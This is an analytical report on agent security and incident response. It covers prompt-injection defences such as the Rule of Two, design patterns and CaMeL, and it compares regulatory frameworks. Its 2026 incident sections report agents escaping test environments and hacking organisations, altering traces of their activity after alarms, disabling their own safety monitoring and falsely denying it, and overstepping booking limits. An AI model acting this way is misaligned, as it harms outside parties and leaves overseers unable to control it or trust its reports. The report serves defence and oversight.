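EchoLeak, the 2025 case on OWASP's list of agent risks, shows that the problem affects widely used products. According to Cross, this vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user. Training staff to be careful with suspicious emails would not have helped. EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, like any ordinary flaw. A supplier can close one route by which data leaves a product, but if David C is right, the model behind it remains confusable, and the next route may need its own fix.

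### The Rule of Two

The simplest published design rule is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

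An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs some other reliable check.

The office assistant has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails (A), searches a private mailbox (B) and sends messages (C). The operator could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders. The operator could also remove B by running it without access to real data, but it couldn't do this job without that data. The most practical choice is to restrict C, so that the assistant writes only to known addresses or waits for the employee to approve each draft.

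Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The order matters because the aim is to stop an attack from going all the way from hostile text through private data to an outside action.

A team can apply the rule in an afternoon, a large advantage over a ten-layer threat model. But the rule depends on judging which senders are trustworthy and which data is sensitive, and a trusted colleague may forward a hostile email. Meta also treats a new session as a fresh start, but the office assistant's saved notes can carry a supplier's words into it, so an operator should probably count any memory that contains outside text as untrusted input.

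Meta acknowledges that the rule has limits. It notes that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes or replace least privilege.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) offer more detailed designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can give reliable safety guarantees, so they ask what useful work a restricted agent could do. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

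| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results, but a user's own prompt might select the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
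| Map-reduce | A separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | Change the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
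| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the first step, such as a database search, but not the reply |

The last column shows why Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the patterns as trade-offs. In one example, an employee asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the boss. With a fixed plan, hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or open another file, but it can still change the schedule that the boss receives.

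Several patterns also require the developer to know the task in advance. An action selector suits a customer service bot that mostly sends people to the right settings page, but it couldn't negotiate a new meeting time.

### How CaMeL handles a harmless request

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, takes the code-then-execute pattern furthest. Besides separating planning from untrusted text, it tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how CaMeL works using a small messaging task, in which an employee asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in the team's general channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

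1. The planning model sees the employee's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, looks for Bob's address in the messages. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable and labels it as coming from untrusted text. The planning model never sees it.
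4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is a small function that examines the tool, the values and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

If someone had posted hostile instructions in the channel, they couldn't have made the assistant forward a file, because the program was already complete and had no such step. They might still have caused the reading model to return the wrong address, and the labels are there to catch this. In the version by Nikolaou and colleagues, every value has one of four levels, from most to least trusted:

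*trusted < user < untrusted < reading model's output*

A value that depends on several others takes the lowest of their trust levels. The text about the meeting is trusted because the planning model wrote it directly into the program. Bob's address has the lowest trust level because it came from the reading model.

One sample policy forbids direct messages to untrusted recipients, so the interpreter would refuse to send this message even if the address were correct, and the employee's reasonable request would go unfulfilled. The operator could loosen the policy to accept any address in the company directory, but an attacker could then redirect the message to the wrong colleague. That would hardly matter for a meeting time but would for a salary review, and software can't decide for the operator which policy to use.

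CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, while CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it starts. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT can detect that a program lacks the approval step, show the planning model the path that breaks the rule and ask for a corrected program. It has to simplify loops to check them in advance, so it may reject some safe programs.

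### What CaMeL's security costs

CaMeL has done very well at stopping attacks in published tests, but its effect on useful work is disputed. *AgentSys* (2026) compares defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted injections, using GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the agent completed 64% of its tasks when not under attack, and 31% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30% of its tasks. The paper was promoting a rival defence, which let through about 4% of attacks and did not reduce task completion.

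*AgentDyn* (2026) reports a worse result for CaMeL on more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks. CaMeL again let no attack through, but it completed no tasks with any of the four models tested, so its perfect security score means little here. It probably failed the tasks because it writes its program before it reads the outside data, and in open-ended work that data often determines the next step.

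*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to multi-agent systems, gives a more favourable assessment. It describes the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest and predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. This is plausible, since CaMeL depends on the planning model to write a correct program, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it was new. All four models in the *AgentDyn* test are also well behind those of late 2026. But better programming won't help when the right plan depends on an email that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

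CaMeL also makes agents slower and more expensive to run. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight filters and prompting methods. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that an adapted version with an extra check for manipulated data used 6.57 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Misleading images on the screen could still deceive it.

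The strongest evidence for tracking data comes from *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). In these attacks, hostile text falsifies the data an agent relies on, without necessarily giving it a new instruction. Separating the planning and reading models cut the success rate from 49% to 25%. Only CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the path a program takes, reduced it to zero. The other defences let through 22% to 50% of the attacks.

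The same researchers found a bug in CaMeL's code that dropped the labels when the reading model extracted values from a tool's response, so untrusted data could get past the policies. Anyone who moves enforcement outside the model has to test the enforcement code as well. A programmer can at least fix such a bug, unlike a model's tendency to follow hostile text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* also cautions that complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments than for a benchmark.

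### What outside enforcement leaves to the model

Even a correct policy permits some harmful actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which adapts the design for companies, points out that a sandbox that allows outgoing email can still leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL can narrow this gap by checking where the message's contents came from. It would help much less against the airline in Bishop Fox's example, which hides part of its price in fees. The booking agent is supposed to use the airline's prices and is allowed to make the purchase, so whether it notices the fees depends on the model's judgement.

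Model-level defences are also much easier to add. A company that buys an agent can benefit from the supplier's improved training as soon as the agent is updated, whereas CaMeL requires a different architecture and someone to maintain the policies. Filters stop unsophisticated attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider them useful for this despite breaking every filter they tested. For an assistant that can only draft text, these defences may be enough.

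Current products mix controls inside and outside the model, so the boundary is not always clear. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends certain commands that would run outside a sandbox to a second model, which can block them. This reviewer is separate from the agent, but hostile text might mislead it too. For Astra, OpenAI gives the model instructions on when it must ask the user before acting, so the model decides whether to stop and ask. An assessor should find out whether a confirmation step works this way or whether code blocks the action until the user responds, because the two can look identical on screen.

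### How much credit a model-level safeguard deserves

The disagreement is partly about which quantity to reduce. An operator's expected loss from injection is roughly

*N × p × L*

where *N* is the number of hostile inputs, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds and *L* is the average damage when one does. Better training and filters reduce *p*, while limits on tools and data mainly reduce *L*. Take 10,000 hostile emails a year and the two resistance rates from OpenAI's internal tests. An agent would follow about 377 of them at the older rate and 21 at Astra's. That is a great improvement if the worst result is a misplaced meeting, but 21 fraudulent payments could still be ruinous. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't learn, and attackers who do will push *p* up.

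A more useful test of a model-level safeguard would have skilled people who know how it works repeatedly attack the whole deployed agent, with its actual tools and filters. Some of the agent's tasks would be vague. The testers would also report how much useful work the agent completed under the same settings, and would repeat the test when the model changed. The bug bounty described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is close to this. Gray Swan is running it for three weeks against production agents, with several AI developers as sponsors. Results broken down by type of action would help operators most, since a safeguard might be reliable enough for calendar changes but not for payments.

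Testing also has a statistical limit. If a safeguard stops every one of *n* independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A safeguard that stops 200 out of 200 attacks could therefore still have a failure rate of 1.5%. To show that an agent would make a fraudulent payment no more than once in 100,000 attacks, testers would need about 300,000 attempts, all unsuccessful, which is more than the 272,000 or so made against all 13 models in Gray Swan's competition. A payment tool that accepts only approved recipients needs far less testing to give the same assurance that money won't go to strangers' accounts.

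## The case for treating the agent itself as a source of incidents

Testing an agent against attacks can't show what it will do when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the office assistant can't find a free slot for the supplier's meeting, so it deletes a colleague's appointment to make room. Its mailbox contains no hostile text for a better filter to catch, and the assistant may well have permission to edit the calendar.

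Some of the guidance published in 2026 therefore asks operators to plan for an agent that acts like a capable insider, as well as one that has been hijacked. Limiting the agent to trusted text protects against hijacking but not against an insider. The agent already holds working credentials, can learn how the systems around it are configured, and may look for another route when a control blocks the first one. The exposure is also greater because the agent could overstep on any task, not just those with hostile input. An agent that handles 1,500 tasks a day and oversteps once in 10,000 would overstep about once a week.

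The comparison with an insider is imperfect because employers deter staff with contracts, discipline and the threat of prosecution, none of which is likely to restrain a model. An agent can also cause an incident without being disloyal. For example, an assistant that deletes a colleague's appointment may be pursuing the goal its user set.

### What agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had left testing environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened. Cybersecurity experts said the test environments lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring.

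One of the organisations was Hugging Face, an open-source AI company. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into it while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, according to the July edition of *Cyber roundup* (2026) from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' professional body. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that such incidents involving their agents went further than they had first reported (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

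OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The number of tasks the agents attempted isn't given, so we can't calculate a failure rate. The case with the largest political effect was a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), reports that the government learned of it only in September, so prompt notification was missing as well as any technical control that failed. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

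The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported incidents during its own routine testing, which the August edition of ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* summarises. Agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the attempt failed because a human maintainer caught it. Some agents also altered traces of their earlier activity after alarms went off. Most of the cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

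AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for these tests and left the agents' internet access unrestricted. It stressed that ordinary users wouldn't encounter the models in this configuration. The incidents are therefore limited evidence of how an office assistant with normal safeguards and a short list of permitted connections would behave. They are better evidence of what such an agent might try if those restrictions failed.

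In a much smaller case from everyday use, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent couldn't reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate connects the case with specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective but in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

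Requiring the user to approve changes to other people's bookings could have prevented the harm. The gym's system also evidently accepted changes it should have refused. Advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks might not have helped, because most people would have considered booking a gym class low-risk.

### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, either to define the task or to keep the agent under human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

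An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat an action caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, and don't regard it as the primary cause of a control incident.

They also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. For the office assistant, the definitions would probably apply as follows:

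| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email gets the assistant to forward confidential messages | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| Without instruction, the assistant breaks into the supplier's calendar system to find a free time | Yes | Yes, for the supplier |
| Without instruction, the assistant promises the supplier a large payment | Yes | Only if this breaks a law or a security or acceptable-use policy |
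| The assistant tries to reach a forbidden website and the network blocks it | Probably a near-miss | Possibly, as a threatened breach of policy |

Excluding prompt injection separates two different problems, which helps in deciding what to repair. But someone who sees an agent forwarding confidential mail won't know which problem it is. Finding out may require searching everything the agent has read, including notes saved weeks earlier. Operators should therefore stop the agent first and classify the event afterwards.

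Because control incidents exclude hijacked agents, an organisation also needs a response plan for prompt injection, even though many of the same controls help with both. For the same reason, counts of control incidents will understate the harm agents cause. The counts may also be open to manipulation, since a developer embarrassed by its model's behaviour would have a reason to blame a suspicious sentence in the agent's input. Someone independent should therefore have access to the evidence.

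Some events will be hard to classify. For example, an attacker might email an agent instructions to fetch a file, and the agent might break into a second system to get it. The attacker asked for the file but may not have directed the break-in.

The agencies don't describe the concept consistently. In a press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". That description would include a payment triggered by prompt injection, which the formal definition excludes, and would leave out an uninstructed action with no effect outside a test environment, which the formal definition could cover. Organisations that want comparable records should use the formal definition.

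### The ten practices

The agencies wrote the ten practices mainly for developers and testers of highly capable agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they particularly concern models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. They follow the five stages of managing an incident:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
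| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Under the first practice, the agencies list ten technical controls:

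1. Limit the agent's access to what its tasks need.
2. Where possible, use infrastructure only once and then discard it, and restrict agents to intended channels when they communicate with each other.
3. Give the agent clear instructions about the scope of its task and any restrictions.
4. Find and restrict the ways an agent could persist after its task or communicate without authorisation. This applies especially to ways of copying the model's weights or running the model unmonitored.
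5. Limit network access, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.
6. Write a policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, and build the means to enforce it automatically.
7. Build ways to block, contain or terminate the agent quickly.
8. Design security on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".
9. Test the controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. Use AI systems as testers only where their own out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.
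10. Follow good engineering practice, so that agents have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

The eighth control departs furthest from ordinary practice. Security teams usually rank weaknesses by how likely an attacker is to find and use them, so a minor configuration error on an internal server may wait months for repair. The error becomes much more urgent if an agent with access to that server is likely to find it while working. This expectation may be excessive for a simple scheduling assistant, but an operator can't safely assume the next model version will be equally limited.

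The third control can't enforce anything, since an agent may ignore its instructions. It is still worth having because it makes incidents easier to recognise. If nobody had told the assistant not to delete appointments, investigators would have to argue about whether an implicit limit existed.

To prepare staff, the agencies recommend clear criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, drills, channels for outsiders to report problems, and partnerships with independent auditors. However, they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, each organisation must decide what counts as a "significant" action, and a cautious developer may appear to have more incidents than a careless one.

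Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives, once they have heard about the risks, to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project. This matters because the team running a delayed test is under the most pressure to resume it.

### The NCSC's interim advice

On 20 August 2026, shortly after the AISI report, the NCSC published advice for organisations of all sizes that build or operate agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the advice as an interim measure that formal guidance will replace. The advice suits an ordinary business better than the American practices do.

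The NCSC's first recommendation is to decide how much autonomy the agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes a range from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act entirely alone, with stronger controls needed as autonomy grows. As with OWASP's principle of least agency, an employer that gives its agent less autonomy avoids a risk it would otherwise have to manage.

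Operators model threats to the agent's prompts, tools, networks and services. The NCSC warns them not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework, because these can be bypassed or may not be enough for higher-risk uses. The AISI tests suggest that somebody may also have switched these safeguards off.

For higher-risk deployments, the NCSC recommends a robust sandbox that blocks network connections by default where possible. It also suggests separating the agent's environment from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. Like the American agencies, it warns that an agent may find weaknesses in these controls and escape. The sandbox therefore needs testing and monitoring, and operators should consider what the agent could reach if it got out. The NCSC includes keys, access grants and logged-in sessions in this "blast radius".

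Finally, operators need to be able to halt the agent immediately, a point also highlighted in MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). According to Mascellino, this may involve cutting off both the agent's network access and its communication with the model. Both can matter because an agent without network access may continue to act on local files, while one without the model can't choose new steps but may have left programs running. Operators should rehearse the shutdown and check that nothing continues afterwards.

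### Over-persistence and misconfiguration

Critics can reasonably object that many of these cases involved ordinary mistakes. Huang traced Anthropic's incidents mainly to faulty operations, including an internet connection that should have been closed. In *Tenable Field CTO on the implications of AI agent escapes* (Collins, 2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable says that calling an agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame. A company that left a connection open shouldn't be able to blame the result on unexplained machine behaviour.

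This is a good argument about responsibility, but the controls are still needed. NIST, NSA and CISA explicitly list exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as a possible control incident. An ordinary program usually doesn't use an open connection unless instructed to, but an agent may use one that a misconfiguration left open because doing so helps with its task.

The objection has more force when the task invites the action. If testers tell an agent to break into a practice network, and an error connects that network to real companies, an agent that attacks those companies may be following its instructions against the wrong target. Investigators would need to know whether it had any indication that the target was real. Treating every such case as evidence that models disregard limits would exaggerate the problem.

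Another possible explanation is over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing a task after it should stop. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

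Even if the agent misunderstood its authority, the operator lost part of its monitoring and couldn't trust the agent's account of what had happened. Clearer instructions might help prevent such a misunderstanding, but they would do little about an agent that understood the limit and ignored it. Keeping the monitoring beyond the agent's reach would help in both cases.

### Who is ready to respond

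Organisations are poorly prepared for incidents of either kind. In a talk abstract that NIST (2026) published for a workshop in May, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote that organisations deploy AI systems faster than they update their response plans. The lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) also wrote in *Thought for the week* in October that few had updated their plans for AI incidents. These are impressions, not survey results, but both practitioners help clients with such incidents.

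More than 400 people attended the workshop, and NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Future work includes updating SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide, and improving monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) told the workshop that the existing guide is for cybersecurity incidents. An agent's unauthorised promise to a supplier might fall outside it.

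In his workshop slides, Saul (2026) advised organisations to do four things before an incident: list the accounts and keys their AI systems use, map where data flows, document how each system fails, and plan what they can isolate without stopping production. This is probably the best starting point for a company that only deploys agents. Planning what to isolate requires a business decision as well as a technical one, since the company may have to manage without the agent for a while.

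### Voluntary practices and affected third parties

The October practices are voluntary, and a company that rents an agent can't carry out those that concern the model's weights. NSA still "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices. The controls on access, networks and shutdown would be the most useful starting point for deployers.

Governments and developers disagree somewhat about whether safety requirements should be mandatory. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, but says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. GovTech Review reports that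 after the Medicare incident, Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory Direction to government entities, which an agent might harm, rather than to the companies that build agents.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordination with affected parties and a channel for reports from outsiders, but they are voluntary, so an organisation harmed by another company's agent can't insist on either. It may not know that an agent was involved. After the workshop, NIST plans to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but that list doesn't mention bystanders such as the open-source maintainer or the gym customer who lost a place in the queue.

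For now, outsiders have to rely mostly on their own defences. The Australian Signals Directorate warns organisations that provide online services to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale. It advises these organisations to scan their software and authenticate users appropriately. This is sound advice, but it means small organisations have to pay to protect themselves from tests they didn't agree to take part in.

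## One deployment compared across the frameworks

All of these frameworks offer advice to a company planning to deploy an agent, but it may be hard to see where their advice would lead to different choices. The customer-support scenario in the May 2026 joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is a useful example because it is short enough to check against each framework.

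An organisation deploys an agent that sorts support tickets and calls internal tools to look up customers' accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another company without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent relies on authorisation decisions it stored when it started, so it can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. The agent is also poorly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those, reads data and manipulates payments.

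The agencies don't explain how the compromised scheduler gets the agent to call those functions. It might use the agent's access directly or deliver an indirect prompt injection. If it uses the access directly, the model plays no part in the attack, so even a model that resisted every injection wouldn't have helped.

### What each framework has for the support agent

The table below covers the scenario's main points of failure and their safeguards. OWASP and MAESTRO mostly name risks, so their columns show the risks a team would have to address. The MAESTRO column uses the seven layers of the 2025 version.

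A dagger (†) marks an interpretation, usually because NIST wrote the requirement for model development or for information systems in general, not for a working support agent. The entries without a dagger come from text about agents.

| | SP 800-218A | SP 800-53 | Joint guidance | OWASP agentic list | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inventory and identity** | Models may need adding to the asset inventory†; silent on agents' identities | Inventory of components (CM-8)†; services prove their identity (IA-9, in no baseline)† | Each agent has its own cryptographic identity; the system refuses any agent missing from a trusted registry | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | Layer 7: impersonated agents, identity attacks |
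| **Permissions** | Least privilege for weights and training pipelines†; silent on what a working agent may do | Only the access a task needs (AC-6, moderate and high)† | Minimum access, with a central check on each request | ASI03 | Privilege escalation across layers |
| **Tools** | Verify third-party components before use† | Only necessary functions (CM-7)†; supplier checks (SR family)† | Approved list of tools and versions, regularly verified | ASI02, tool misuse; ASI04, supply chain | Layer 3: compromised components; layer 7: tool misuse |
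| **Untrusted input** | Validate inputs and outputs, and clean or drop bad ones† | Check that inputs are valid (SI-10, moderate and high)† | Filter inputs and validate what tools return | ASI01, goal hijack; ASI06, memory poisoning | Layers 1 and 3: hostile input |
| **Isolation** | Consider separating execution environments† | Control traffic at the boundary (SC-7)† and information flows (AC-4, moderate and high)† | Separate domains for high-risk agents | ASI08, cascading failures† | Layer 4: movement between systems |
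| **Logging** | Log and analyse all model inputs and outputs† | Decide which events to log (AU-2)† | Log tool use, privilege changes and exchanges between agents | No entry of its own | Layer 5: false monitoring data, leaks through logs |
| **Human approval** | Consider keeping models from making significant security decisions without a person† | Two people authorise chosen actions (AC-3(2), in no baseline)† | A person approves high-impact actions; the agent doesn't decide which those are | ASI09, exploitation of human trust | Not among the threats listed by layer |
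| **Incident response** | Criteria for stopping a model or rolling it back† | Prepare for, contain and recover from incidents (IR-4)† | Tested procedures for a compromised agent | No entry of its own; ASI10, rogue agents, is one case to plan for† | Not among the threats listed by layer |

Reading across a row also involves interpretation, because none of the five frameworks includes a point-by-point mapping to the other four. The official links are looser. SP 800-218A maps many of its tasks to OWASP's 2023 list for language model applications, because the agentic list did not come out until more than a year later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work and MITRE's ATLAS for threat modelling, and refer developers to the SSDF. They list the agentic Top 10 as further reading but cite neither SP 800-53 nor MAESTRO. NIST plans to draw on SP 800-218A for its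 control overlays, so an official mapping between that profile and SP 800-53 may eventually appear.

### The shared core

All five frameworks would have given the organisation a reason to examine the scheduling component before connecting it. They all call, in some form, for knowing the agent's components, giving each only the access it needs, and distrusting outside input. Most also call for keeping records of what happened. An organisation that took only these steps would probably have prevented the attack or greatly reduced the damage.

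The discussion of AC-6 in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* suggests that organisations consider creating additional processes, roles and accounts to achieve least privilege. If the scheduler had its own account, with access only to the appointment diary, the attacker would have gained a list of appointments.

The stored authorisation decisions are harder to map to the frameworks. An assessor checking AC-3 might find nothing wrong, since somebody had approved the access at start-up. The OWASP list comes closer with ASI03, which Fidelis Security, a security vendor, summarises as covering delegated permissions, cached credentials and trust between agents. A stored decision isn't quite the same as a stored credential, but both let an attacker reuse an earlier permission. Only the joint guidance directly addresses the fault, by recommending a check on each request.

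The scenario may make the frameworks look more alike than they are. The agencies wrote it to illustrate poor design and configuration, which conventional controls handle well. But the agent could also start granting refunds without being attacked, because refunded customers stop complaining and their tickets close sooner. Checking the scheduler wouldn't help, and the agent's inputs would all be genuine. The organisation would need limits on what the agent may do with its legitimate access, which SP 800-218A barely covers.

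### Low-risk tasks and the push for adoption

The joint guidance recommends limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Account data is usually sensitive, so an organisation that followed this advice would let the agent sort tickets and leave customers' accounts to its staff. This would be much safer, but the organisation would lose a large part of the benefit it wanted from the agent.

By contrast, United States policy encourages adoption. In its January 2026 request for information, NIST warned that security problems could hold back "widespread adoption that would otherwise advance U.S. economic competitiveness" and asked how far security risks were hindering it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in the same period and announced listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, including in finance. CISA and NSA co-wrote the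 joint guidance, so an American company can receive both messages from its own government.

These positions can be reconciled in the long run, because companies are more likely to adopt agents they consider secure. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, told NIST that it expects the public and businesses to adopt agents more readily once developers have addressed the deeper security problems.

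But a company deploying a support agent this month has to decide what to do in the meantime. The joint guidance advises putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency for now. NIST's request contains no comparable advice. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read but not change the account belonging to the ticket it is handling. This still breaks the "non-sensitive" rule, but it follows the agencies' other advice to expand an agent's access in stages.

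### One approval or a check on every request

Under the federal process, an official authorises a system and the agency then monitors it. The joint guidance recommends that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request. The two are compatible in principle because the official accepts the risk of running the support agent, while the decision point allows or refuses each account lookup. An official could make the decision point a condition of authorisation.

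They conflict when an organisation lets the first approval replace the later checks. In the scenario, access that may have seemed reasonable at start-up became a standing permission, and nobody checked whether each later use was reasonable.

Checking every request isn't enough by itself. If the rule is only that the support agent may read accounts, the decision point will approve any number of lookups by an attacker. The check must also use which ticket is open and which customer it belongs to. That information changes between requests, which is the main reason to repeat the check.

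Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that agents' switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, and that their unpredictability makes them hard to control with rules. This is a problem for both a decision point and a one-time approval, since both apply rules written in advance. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, proposes combining deterministic controls, which always treat the same request the same way, with defences that use a model's reasoning.

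The combination sounds sensible, but the operator must decide which defence takes precedence when they conflict. If a fixed rule forbids a refund and a reasoning model would approve it, letting the model overrule the rule would bring back the weakness the rule was meant to remove. Letting the model only add refusals would be safer but would lead to more rejected requests.

### An asset to protect or an actor to restrain

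Booth and colleagues treat an AI model mainly as an asset that someone might steal or tamper with. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent as an actor that may break its operator's limits. The joint guidance takes both views, describing agents as targets for attackers and recommending that each be a separate principal with restricted authority.

For the support agent, protection means keeping the attacker away from its components, credentials and settings. Restraint means preventing the agent from issuing a refund on its own, even if nobody has tampered with it. Most organisations need both, but the two can conflict over how much power to give the agent for its own defence. An agent that could inspect its own settings and disconnect a suspicious scheduler might stop the attack early, but it could also disconnect a component that was monitoring it. The Australian Signals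 Directorate and its partners favour restraint here, since they would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

The two views also lead to different investigations. An investigator who sees the agent only as a victim may accept its account of the incident once the attacker is locked out, while one who sees it as an actor would want evidence the agent couldn't alter. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system logs. Checking the agent's account this way is the safer default, because nobody knows at the start of an investigation whether the agent was only a victim.

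### What counts as an incident

The attack on the support agent is a cybersecurity incident. It is not a control incident under the October definition, because an attacker directed the agent's actions. If the agent granted unauthorised refunds with no attacker involved, that would probably be a control incident. It is less clear whether that would also be a cybersecurity incident, because the agent's account had permission to issue refunds. The answer may depend on how the company worded its policies.

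Companies had raised this problem before the October definition existed. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the filings to NIST in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a paper for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They report that Anthropic and Microsoft considered the existing federal definitions a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm. The new category fills much of that gap.

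NIST's November report on incident management uses a broader definition, which would cover both versions of the support agent's failure. The broad definition is better for making sure that someone responds, and the narrow one is better for studying how often agents exceed their limits unprompted. Comparing counts based on different definitions causes problems.

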